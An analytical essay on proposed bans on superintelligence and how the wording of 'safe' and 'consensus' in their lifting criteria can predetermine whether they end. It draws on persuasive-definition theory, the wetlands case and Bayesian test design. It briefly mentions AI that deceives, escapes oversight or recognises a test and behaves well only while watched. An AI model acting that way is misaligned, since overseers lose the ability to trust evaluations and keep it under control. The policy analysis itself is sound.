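# How definitions of "safe" and "consensus" can decide in advance whether a ban on superintelligence is ever lifted

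## Proposed bans on superintelligence and what would end them

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies explicitly aim to build it. Critics worry about mass unemployment and about the power it would give whoever controlled it. Their main worry is that nobody would control it, which some of them expect would lead to human extinction. Since late 2025, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed banning its development by national law or treaty.

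Some of these proposals are conditional bans, which state what must be true before the prohibition ends. The lifting criterion is the written test for whether those conditions have been met. If a ban lasts until superintelligence is "safe", whoever defines "safe" largely determines how long the ban lasts, and almost everyone with influence over AI cares how long that is.

### The statement of October 2025

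The best-known conditional ban is a one-sentence statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until the work has "strong public buy-in" and scientists have reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak of Apple, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement had 32,214 signatures when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the early reactions in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. FLI also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable,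 while 5% supported the status quo (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

A short preamble defines superintelligence, but the terms in the conditions for lifting the ban are undefined. It is unclear how large a majority makes a consensus "broad", or whether the scientists include philosophers, economists and employees of the companies that want to build superintelligence. "Safely" could mean a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe or a one-in-a-hundred chance. "Controllably" does not specify who would have control. The "public" might be American voters or everyone alive, and "will be done" is a forecast about developers' conduct as much as a judgement on a design. Nobody is responsible for announcing that the conditions have been met.

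The loose wording let people sign the statement while disagreeing about what it meant. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading, a developer could meet the condition by putting those measures in place. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, said that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If Fry is right, no developer could ever build it "controllably", and the ban would be permanent despite the word "until". Both quotations come from the institute's own announcement.

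### Whether the vagueness matters

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thought the statement counterproductive. As Mowshowitz relays his argument, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible without global coordination to enforce a ban, and that coordination would require a world body with nearly unchecked power. Ball concludes that the statement is pleasant to sign only because it doesn't specify how a ban would work, and that any operational version "would not feel nice to sign".

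The essayist Scott Alexander replied that a vague declaration of values is useful because it lets people who care about something discover how many others care too, and specific plans can come afterwards. He also asked why even the version that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball partly accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, and said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. He objected to "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he took the "until" clause for a concession to people like Ball.

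The signatories ask for a consensus, which scientists often reach without anything close to proof. Ball's paraphrase, "until proven safe", raises that standard, and he then objects to the stricter version. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post went further and asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. If none had, the commenter argued, the statement was an excuse to hold AI down "more or less forever". Mowshowitz, who also signed, doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He reads the statement as a demand that the risk be very low and that someone make a strong case for going ahead.

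Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, replied to Ball that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence.

The example supports Tegmark as far as the statement goes, but it is weaker support for a statute. Legislators who had to define "child" were deciding where a ban would apply, and if they set the age a year too low, the rest of the ban stood. The undefined words in the FLI statement determine how long the ban lasts. Defining "safely" too loosely would end the whole prohibition, and defining it too strictly would make it permanent. A legislature that leaves the definitions for later may have to write them when a particular system is up for approval and everyone knows which wording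 would let it through.

### What the drafters count as superintelligence

Three groups have written longer texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, produced a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the treaty as an example of what the FLI's prohibition could look like in practice. In Britain, the nonprofit ControlAI wrote a bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament on 8 September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie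 Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The proposed bans do not all cover the same thing, and even a single campaign may use several definitions. The FLI's preamble refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its announcement refers to "most". Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, differs from press accounts of the bill they introduced, such as Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Sobel proposed another wording, which appears in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, before he took up the one in ControlAI's May 2026 draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

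| Source of the definition | A system is superintelligent if it … |
|---|---|
| FLI preamble, quoted by Mowshowitz | can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| FLI announcement, by Hardin | can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| Summary of the US bill, by Sanders and Casar | matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or would do so after easy modification; or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
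| US bill as introduced, according to Stan | beats human performance in most domains or tasks; or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Sobel's earlier amendment, from ControlAI | can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
| UK draft bill, from ControlAI | can seriously damage UK security because it is able to neutralise or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
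| Draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues | has enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity |

The choice between "match or exceed" and "exceed" can affect whether a ban covers an existing product. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. Astra could therefore fairly have been called an illegal superintelligence under a definition that said "match or exceed", while "exceed" would have left OpenAI room to argue that it was not one.

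A more basic difference is whether a definition refers to performance or danger. A system could outthink every human and harm no one, so a definition by performance leaves the question of safety open. The UK draft and the treaty include the danger in the definition itself. Much then depends on what "can" means. If it refers to raw capability, a system stays under the UK ban however safely it behaves. But if a court took the safeguards around a system into account, a developer with convincing controls could argue that its system cannot do serious damage and so is not legally a superintelligence. The dispute about safety would then be about whether the ban covers the system, and could take place even if the law had no criterion for lifting the ban.

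### A permanent ban beside a temporary pause

Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), makes the same distinction. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison.

The pause, as Stan describes it, would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

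This criterion concerns the regulator, so the pause can end without anyone showing that an AI system is safe. Safety is addressed through the department's rules, which the sponsors' summary says are meant to ensure safe and secure development. A secretary who wanted the industry to resume work could issue minimal rules within a few months. A Congress that wanted the pause to continue could decline to fund the department's posts, because the pause cannot end until the department is fully staffed. The staffing condition is at least easy to check, unlike "broad scientific consensus".

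None of the published descriptions of the permanent ban say what would justify lifting it. In practice, "permanent" means until a later Congress repeals the law, for whatever reasons it finds persuasive. Not every supporter seems to want more than that. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in support of the bill in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

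The threshold for the permanent ban is the more pressing matter, because the ban also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Press reports mention the capacity to automate AI research, to hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, points out that one such trait is enough to trigger the ban, and that the ban covers possessing and funding a system as well as building it. Schlangen also cites the sponsors' press material, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can already circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. By that description, the bill would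 outlaw models that the leading laboratories already have.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and a press release is a poor guide to how a court would read "automate". But the objection has some other support. Schlangen cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. The bill's criterion can also be met by "greatly" accelerating research, though Schlangen concedes that one could debate whether a doubling is enough.

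If the objection is right, a large model that helps with AI research would fall under both the pause and the permanent ban, so it would still be banned after the pause ended. To get the ban lifted, the developer would probably have to remove the offending trait, a process that the sponsors want the new department to supervise. In practice, the restrictions on most advanced AI would then end when a model passed whatever test the department used to decide that it no longer deceives people or no longer speeds up research.

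The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti notes, and even a sympathetic safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call it wanted "a more measured approach". By November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The full bill mentions that term once and does not define it. In the interview that Reason links to, Casar said that such development could not go on unabated "until we have better control on the situation", which makes the ban conditional again and sets an even looser condition than the FLI's.

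### A ban with no lifting clause

ControlAI's draft for the UK Parliament contains no clause under which the ban would end. Developing a superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk would be an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for an individual.

The draft is also unusually strict about what a developer may offer in its defence. Under clause 7, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that its work was meant to bring benefits or that it was following a voluntary safety code. This strictness is understandable. Sanders's office says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each promised at some point to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none of them took meaningful steps to honour the promise. Each company was left to judge for itself whether its condition had been met. Clause 8 goes further. A court deciding whether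 someone acted recklessly must consider the precautions they took, except those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent one from being created. A defendant would therefore get no credit for work on making a superintelligence safe, which is exactly what the FLI's signatories say they are waiting for.

Some of that work might be a crime. Clause 14 forbids "automated AI research and development", which is defined to include AI systems that generate or refine evaluation methods with material autonomy. On its face, this covers AI that designs safety tests for other AI. A country with this law might therefore struggle to gather the evidence that would justify repealing it, although human researchers could continue this work.

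The same drafters wrote restrictions short of the ban that the government must keep justifying. The Secretary of State must prescribe precautions that stop AI systems from getting materially better at certain dangerous skills, such as cyberattack and manipulation, but must first lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament. The assessment must set out the threats, how each precaution reduces them, and the evidence that the precautions together give "a reasonable degree of assurance" and restrict no more than the threats require. The minister reviews all this at least every six months. An emergency direction to a company lapses after six months unless the minister reviews it, finds that the danger persists, and gives Parliament reasons for renewing it.

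None of those reviews covers the prohibition on superintelligence. The assessment could lead a minister to loosen the rules on training data, for example, but the ban would not change. The draft doesn't leave ending the ban to diplomacy either. Clause 32 obliges the government to seek a worldwide ban and lists what the agreement should include, from verification to the accession of new states, but the list doesn't cover how the agreement might end.

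Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition in Sobel's bill, which is almost word for word the same as the one in the May draft. The bill is a private member's bill, and very few of those become law. The government declined to support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

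### Conditions left open

Of the three texts, only MIRI's comes with an account of what would end the ban on superintelligence itself. The whole case for the treaty depends on current methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short version for general readers, predicts catastrophe if superhuman AI is built "using present methods". Better methods would remove the reason for the ban, at least in principle.

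The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues intend it to last until the conditions around AI development "are no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest that this may involve a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, and "an established consensus" that methods for aligning a superintelligence work. It may also involve strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues write that the exact details remain open to debate.

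This is more informative than the FLI's sentence. It gives some indication of how long the evidence must accumulate, and it makes clear that ending the ban need not mean unrestricted development. But the difficult words are still there, and the drafters' own view of the science makes one of them harder to apply. They expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. The treaty keeps everyone well below those levels, so its track record would come from weaker systems. A sceptic could always reply that the problems solved so far were the easy ones, while an enthusiast could cite the same solutions to declare the field a success.

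The treaty is much more definite about who decides. It is governed by an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and any proactive decision needs the agreement of all members. Lifting the restrictions would presumably fall under this rule, so either government could keep the ban in force even if scientists reached their consensus. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to be hard to leave early. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but still be too short, and they discuss a halt that could last decades.

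The ban could also end without its conditions being met. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what takes 10²⁵ today, so a ban with a fixed threshold would weaken even if no one voted to change it. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. The drafters also admit that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

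Supporters of development could end a conditional ban early by defining "safe" by tests that unsafe systems would also pass. Opponents could keep the ban in force permanently by setting a standard of proof that no obtainable evidence could meet, even for a safe system.

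## When the choice of a criterion decides the verdict

Both moves work because a word can keep its effect after its meaning has changed. The philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the standard account in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). He said a persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning, while leaving its emotional force roughly the same, in order to redirect people's attitudes, though this purpose may be unconscious.

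Stevenson's main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired those qualities, so the word became a compliment. Then a man who cared more about imaginative sensitivity announced that it was the "true" meaning of culture. Nobody had used the word in exactly that way before, but if his neighbours accepted the definition, they would start giving sensitive people the admiration they had kept for well-read ones. Stevenson thought that the words "real" and "true" often signalled such definitions.

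Strategic redefinition means choosing or changing the meaning of a criterion's terms to get a verdict already wanted. It doesn't have to persuade anyone, as long as a rule attaches a consequence to a word with more than one available meaning. Calling AI "safe" expresses approval of it, but in a conditional ban the word also has a legal effect. A minister who redefines "safe" changes what developers may do, even if the public's opinion of AI doesn't improve.

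### A pledge about wetlands

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton applied Stevenson's idea to politics in *Persuasive Definitions and Public Policy Arguments* (2012). He borrowed the statisticians' phrase "friendly definition" for one that favours the definer's argument, and analysed five cases in which a definition brought significant gains to some interest groups and losses to others. Walton and the American rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa both studied the word "wetland".

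George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign that there would be "no net loss of wetlands". Four federal agencies were then using different definitions of "wetland", according to daveberta.ca's *what's a wetland anyway?*. Ten days before Bush took office, scientists at the agencies introduced a new definition that nearly doubled the protected area. In August 1991 his administration proposed a narrower one, which by a rough estimate would have removed about 30 million acres from protection. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bush Redefines Wetlands; Scientists Concerned* puts actual losses at between 290,000 and 455,000 acres a year. At that rate, farmers and builders would take at least 65 years to destroy as much wetland as the new definition would have excluded. Bush told reporters that there would still be no net loss, but added that there was "some redefinition".

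Vice President Dan Quayle's staff defended the new criteria as "strict and fair" in a memorandum that the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted. Michael Deland, who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, said that the criteria would still protect far more land than the government had protected when Bush made his pledge. Reason's *The Swamp Thing* (1991) criticised the earlier definition for covering a North Dakota corn field where water collected for about a week each year.

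In *Defining Reality*, Schiappa proposes that people in such disputes ask what should count as a thing in a particular context, "given our needs and interests", instead of what the thing is. This at least brings the choice into the open, though farmers and biologists have different needs. Walton wanted people to treat a definition as an argument. Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, turn his view into rules. Under two of them, the definer always bears the burden of proof and must have a sufficient reason for replacing the existing meaning.

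Those rules suit "wetland" better than "safe superintelligence" because they favour established usage. The terms in the FLI statement have no established usage, so anyone who fills them in is proposing a definition and has to justify it. Even where a traditional meaning exists, the person who relies on it may also be trying to win the argument. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, makes this point in criticising Stevenson, who suspected persuasion only when someone introduced a new meaning.

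### Neighbouring moves

Scientists and legislators often give words technical meanings, mostly without trying to win an argument. Stevenson thought a speaker who only wants to draw a distinction will not much mind which word people use for it. If a regulator would be content to call the systems that pass its tests "Class B", it has merely stipulated a meaning. If it insists on "safe", it should explain why. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, similarly asks for a reason to attach the new sense to the disputed word when a new word was available. Justifying the choice of word isn't quite enough in a statute, because legislators can make a ban end for "Class B" systems as easily as for "safe" ones. They would then have to explain why the ban should end for Class B systems.

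Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after someone has met it or is about to. For example, a treaty body moves the goalposts if it asks for five years of trouble-free operation and then, after five years, asks for ten. Strategic redefinition can overlap with this, but it can also happen before there is any system to judge, when someone sets the wrong standard at the start and so never has to change it.

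The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named another related tactic, the motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant land that was hard to defend, and the motte was a dank stone tower to which the inhabitants retreated under attack. Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) describes how people make an exciting claim until a critic presses them, fall back on a dull one they can defend, and return to the exciting claim when the critic has gone. Scott Alexander helped to popularise the term in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex.

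An AI company would be switching between two meanings of "safe" if it advertised a model as safe and, whenever experts objected, explained that the model had merely passed the company's own tests. An opponent of AI could do the same by asking for ordinary product safety in public debate and for proof against every conceivable failure in a drafting committee. A redefinition in a statute needs only one meaning, because once it is in force, nobody has to fall back on a more modest claim when challenged.

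In a later post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel adds that a motte-and-bailey is a body of claims rather than a single argument, so different people can hold its two parts. Stuart Russell reads the sentence that the FLI's signatories endorsed much more mildly than Stephen Fry does, but accusing the signatories of a motte-and-bailey seems unfair unless the moderate reading helps protect the absolute one from criticism. The fact that both men signed the sentence doesn't show that it does.

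People also change definitions because they have learned something. Copernican astronomers defined a planet by its orbit around the sun, whereas their predecessors had put the earth at the centre. Aberdein notes that if anyone accused them of changing the subject, they could point at the planets. For more abstract terms, he suggests showing that the new definition preserves a core of the old meaning, which for "safe" presumably includes not killing large numbers of people.

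The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed a different rule. It permits a redefinition that uses a theory to settle borderline cases, but forbids one that moves a clear case from one side to the other. Aberdein objects that the definer's own theory may be what made a case look borderline. Nobody has yet seen a clear case of a safe superintelligence, so under this rule almost any definition of "safe" could pass as settling borderline cases.

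Asking whether a definition is persuasive doesn't help much either. Pruś and Aberdein call a definition persuasive if someone offers it in support of a disputed claim when an alternative exists. They count the astronomers' 2006 definition of "planet", which excluded Pluto, as persuasive. By that standard, nearly every definition of "safe" in a debate about ending a ban will be persuasive, including the honest ones. An honest reviser, unlike a strategic one, has a reason that would still have been good enough if it had led to the unwelcome verdict.

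### How much a test can tell

Motives are hard to observe, but simple probability can show the effect of a criterion. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and imagine 1,000 safe systems and 1,000 unsafe ones taking the same test.

If the test is easy, 990 of 1,000 safe systems might pass, along with 950 of 1,000 unsafe ones. A pass then raises the probability that a system is safe only from 50% to 51%, because 990 of the 1,940 systems that pass are safe. If the test is nearly impossible, one safe system might pass and no unsafe ones. A failure then leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%, because 999 of the 1,999 systems that fail are safe. A useful test might pass 800 safe systems and 50 unsafe ones, in which case a pass raises the probability to 94% and a failure lowers it to 17%.

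In general, let *p* be the probability of safety before the test, *a* the chance that a safe system passes and *b* the chance that an unsafe one does. Bayes' rule gives the probability of safety after a pass:

P(safe | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If a system fails the test, 1 − *a* replaces *a* and 1 − *b* replaces *b*. The test's discrimination is *a* − *b*, the probability that a safe system passes minus the probability that an unsafe one does.

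| Test | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Discrimination | Chance of a pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% | 0.04 | 97% | 51% | 17% |
| Near-impossible | 0.1% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.05% | 100% | about 50% |
| Useful | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | 42.5% | 94% | 17% |

A criterion decides the verdict in advance when safe and unsafe systems get almost the same result. This happens when the criterion is so narrow that nearly everything passes, or so demanding that nearly everything fails. A regulator who followed the easy test would make the right decision 52% of the time, and one who followed the near-impossible test would do so 50.05% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. With the useful test, the regulator would be right 87.5% of the time.

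The near-impossible test looks better than this if one considers only a pass, which would be conclusive because no unsafe system ever passes. But 1,999 of the 2,000 systems fail, and the regulator learns almost nothing about them. With the easy test, the informative result is a failure. Failing it is as bad a sign as failing the useful test, since five unsafe systems fail for every safe one, but only 3% of systems fail. Someone defending either test can therefore make it sound rigorous by truthfully describing its rare result.

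The near-impossible test never lets an unsafe system through, so a supporter of the ban might call it exactly right. A permanent ban would also block every unsafe system if it held, and the test's only advantage over it is that one safe system in a thousand passes. Anyone content with that should probably argue openly for a permanent ban.

Suppose a strict test passes 30% of safe systems and 0.1% of unsafe ones. Its discrimination is 0.299, well below that of the useful test, and it wrongly holds back 700 of every thousand safe systems. But it lets through only one of every thousand unsafe systems, compared with 50 for the useful test, and a pass raises the probability of safety to 99.7%. Somebody who thinks a single unsafe superintelligence could end humanity has good reason to prefer the strict test. Discrimination counts both kinds of error equally, but how much worse one is than the other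 is partly a value judgement, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

The starting probability also matters. A pessimist who thinks a system has only a 1% chance of being safe will raise that estimate to 14% after it passes the useful test, so refusing to lift the ban at that point is not necessarily bad faith. Passes on three independent tests of the same quality would raise the estimate to about 98%. It would take about 67 independent passes on easy tests to equal one pass on the useful test. A developer's long list of passed tests may therefore be very weak evidence of safety, particularly if the tests resemble one another.

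Nobody knows *a* and *b* exactly for real systems, so regulators would have to estimate them, for instance by trying the test on weaker systems with known flaws. Supporters and opponents could still disagree about the estimates, but they would at least be disagreeing about something measurable.

### Signs of strategic use

Aberdein warns that a charge of persuasive definition is much easier to make than to rebut, and that people could use it to discredit reasonable arguments. An accuser therefore needs evidence, which might come from the timing of a definition, the direction in which it changes, unequal rigour, or someone's refusal to accept the same criterion if it were expected to give the opposite verdict.

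*Constructed Criteria*, a psychological study of job discrimination, supports paying attention to when criteria are chosen. Participants assigned male and female applicants to jobs that people associate with one gender. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

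The wetlands case is harder to judge. The White House narrowed the definition after seeing how much land the old one covered, which looks suspicious. But nobody can find out that a definition includes corn fields until somebody applies it, and a rule against late changes would preserve every early mistake. Writing a criterion early doesn't prove that it was chosen fairly either, because anyone who can predict that 97% of systems will pass an easy test can write that test years in advance.

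Changes that always favour the side making them are also suspicious, but any honest correction has to favour somebody. If the 1989 definition was too broad, narrowing it would have pleased developers whatever the motive. Which side a change favours can also depend on the starting point. The proposal reduced protection compared with 1989 but, if Deland was right, increased it compared with 1988. A series of changes is better evidence than one, but if honest changes were equally likely to help or hurt the reviser, three in a row would still all help one time in eight. Honest changes may also tend to go in one direction. If AI systems get better at passing tests without getting safer, honest evaluators will have to make the tests harder each time, and developers will complain that the standard keeps changing.

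Unequal rigour means asking for strong evidence against the preferred verdict and accepting weak evidence for it. Under the 1991 proposal, land counted as a wetland only if exact measurements showed that water covered it for 15 consecutive days and saturated it for 21. But government experts who tried out the rule found "little or no scientific evidence" for any particular duration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Assail Proposed Rules for Wetlands*.

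With AI it is harder to tell when unequal rigour is unfair. An opponent of development might treat one contrived laboratory experiment as proof of danger and dismiss a similar experiment in which the model behaved well. One failure does show that failure is possible, and one success doesn't rule it out, so this may not be the double standard it appears to be. The stakes may also justify a higher standard for "safe" than for "unsafe". Unequal rigour is a more convincing sign of unfairness when neither reason applies, as when someone objects to small samples only in studies whose conclusions they dislike.

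The most direct check on a criterion is to ask people whether they would still accept it if they expected the opposite result. A developer who wants a pass to end the ban should agree that a failure keeps it in force. An opponent who cites a failed test as grounds for the ban should be able to say what a pass would change. The opponent may honestly answer that it would change little, because some tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. A bridge that holds under a lorry, for example, may still collapse in a storm. Such an opponent can show good faith by naming other obtainable evidence that would be enough to lift the ban. If there is none, the opponent supports a permanent ban rather than a conditional one, which is a respectable position.

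A developer's promise to accept either result can also mean little. With the easy test, the developer has only a 3% chance of failing and having to accept that result. The promise means much more if both results are likely.

### Predetermination by accident

A criterion can decide the verdict in advance even if nobody intends it to. Pruś and Aberdein point out that a definition can involve a logical mistake without any intent to deceive. Suppose a committee of conscientious scientists agrees on twenty requirements, and a safe system has an 80% chance of meeting each one. If those chances are independent, only about 1% of safe systems will meet them all, so requirements that are individually reasonable add up to a nearly permanent ban. A test can also be too easy by accident, if engineers design it for today's chatbots and legislators later apply it to systems clever enough to recognise it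 and behave well while it lasts.

A developer with bad motives can also make a good test misleading. In the example, an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing the useful test. If its developer runs fourteen independent tests of that quality and reports only a pass, the chance of getting at least one pass to report is about 51%. Each test is as good as before, but the 5% figure no longer applies to the result the regulator sees. Motive therefore matters when a regulator decides whom to trust to choose or revise the tests.

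A bad criterion can be corrected without proving the motive behind it. The four wetlands agencies sent teams to test the 1991 proposal at hundreds of sites. In West Virginia, the Los Angeles Times reported, none of the 18 sites they visited would have qualified for protection, and a team in the West concluded that most wetlands there would lose it. The White House had ordered the agencies to keep the reports secret, which may suggest that it had doubts about the proposal. But the rule would have denied those sites protection even if its drafters had made an honest mistake about water. Officials then said that the policy was under review and that the final rule would take account of the field tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Aides Said to Rethink Wetlands Policy Changes*. Bill Clinton's administration eventually withdrew the proposed definition and kept Bush's goal of no net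 loss, according to Blumm's *The Clinton Wetlands Plan* (1994).

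## What "safe" can mean

A test can separate safe systems from unsafe ones only after somebody has decided what "safe" means. Regulators have used at least five meanings of the word, and the same system can be safe under one and unsafe under another.

A hypothetical AI system would save a million lives a year through better medicine, but each year it would also have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The system it would replace is half as likely to cause such an accident. The new system has passed every test in the relevant technical standard.

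| Meaning of "safe" | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No possibility of harm | Unsafe | An accident is possible |
| Risk below a stated number | Depends on the number | It meets a limit of one in 1,000 a year and misses a limit of one in a million |
| Benefits outweigh harms | Safe | It saves a million lives a year and costs 100 on average |
| No worse than what it replaces | Unsafe | Its accident risk is double the older system's |
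| Conformity with a technical standard | Safe | It passed every test |

### No possibility of harm

In 1958 the US Congress adopted the strictest meaning for one kind of harm, cancer. Under the Delaney Clause, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, however small the risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court applied a matching clause on colour additives to two dyes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other, and wanted to allow both. The court ruled that the clause made no exception for trivial risks.

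The clause is still in force for food additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 for use in food because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the cancer-causing mechanism does not occur in humans.

Some pesticide residues also fell under the clause until 1996. By then laboratories could detect far smaller traces than in 1958, so the rule had become stricter without anyone amending it. Congress replaced it for pesticides with a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure. Under that standard, which still sounds close to zero risk, the House committee that handled the bill expected regulators to accept a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million.

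The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar policy on workplaces in 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to one. It presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could feasibly meet. It had not first found that 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. The court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car unsafe.

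Lawyers often cite that sentence as the court's holding, but only four of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion. William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, objected that Congress had not told the agency where on the continuum of safety to set its limit. The same objection could be made against a conditional ban that leaves "safe" undefined.

### Risk below a stated number

Stevens wrote, as examples, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and he left the agency to decide where between them to draw the line.

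A numerical limit on risk also has to specify the period it covers. Industry witnesses in the benzene case estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one in 90,000 a year for each worker, or about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The annual figure sounds negligible, but the career figure is close to Stevens's example of a significant risk.

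Nuclear power is the usual model for a numerical limit on AI. Max Tegmark, debating Dean Ball in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, said the law requires a company to show a meltdown risk below "one in 10,000 years" before it can start building a reactor. The figure is real, but it comes from policy rather than law.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors, and its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the history of its figure for core melts. The commission proposed in 1982 that the likelihood of a large-scale core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. It kept the figure in a trial policy in 1983 and dropped it from the final policy in 1986. In 1990 it called the figure a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its regulations, and added that staff should not impose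 such objectives as requirements.

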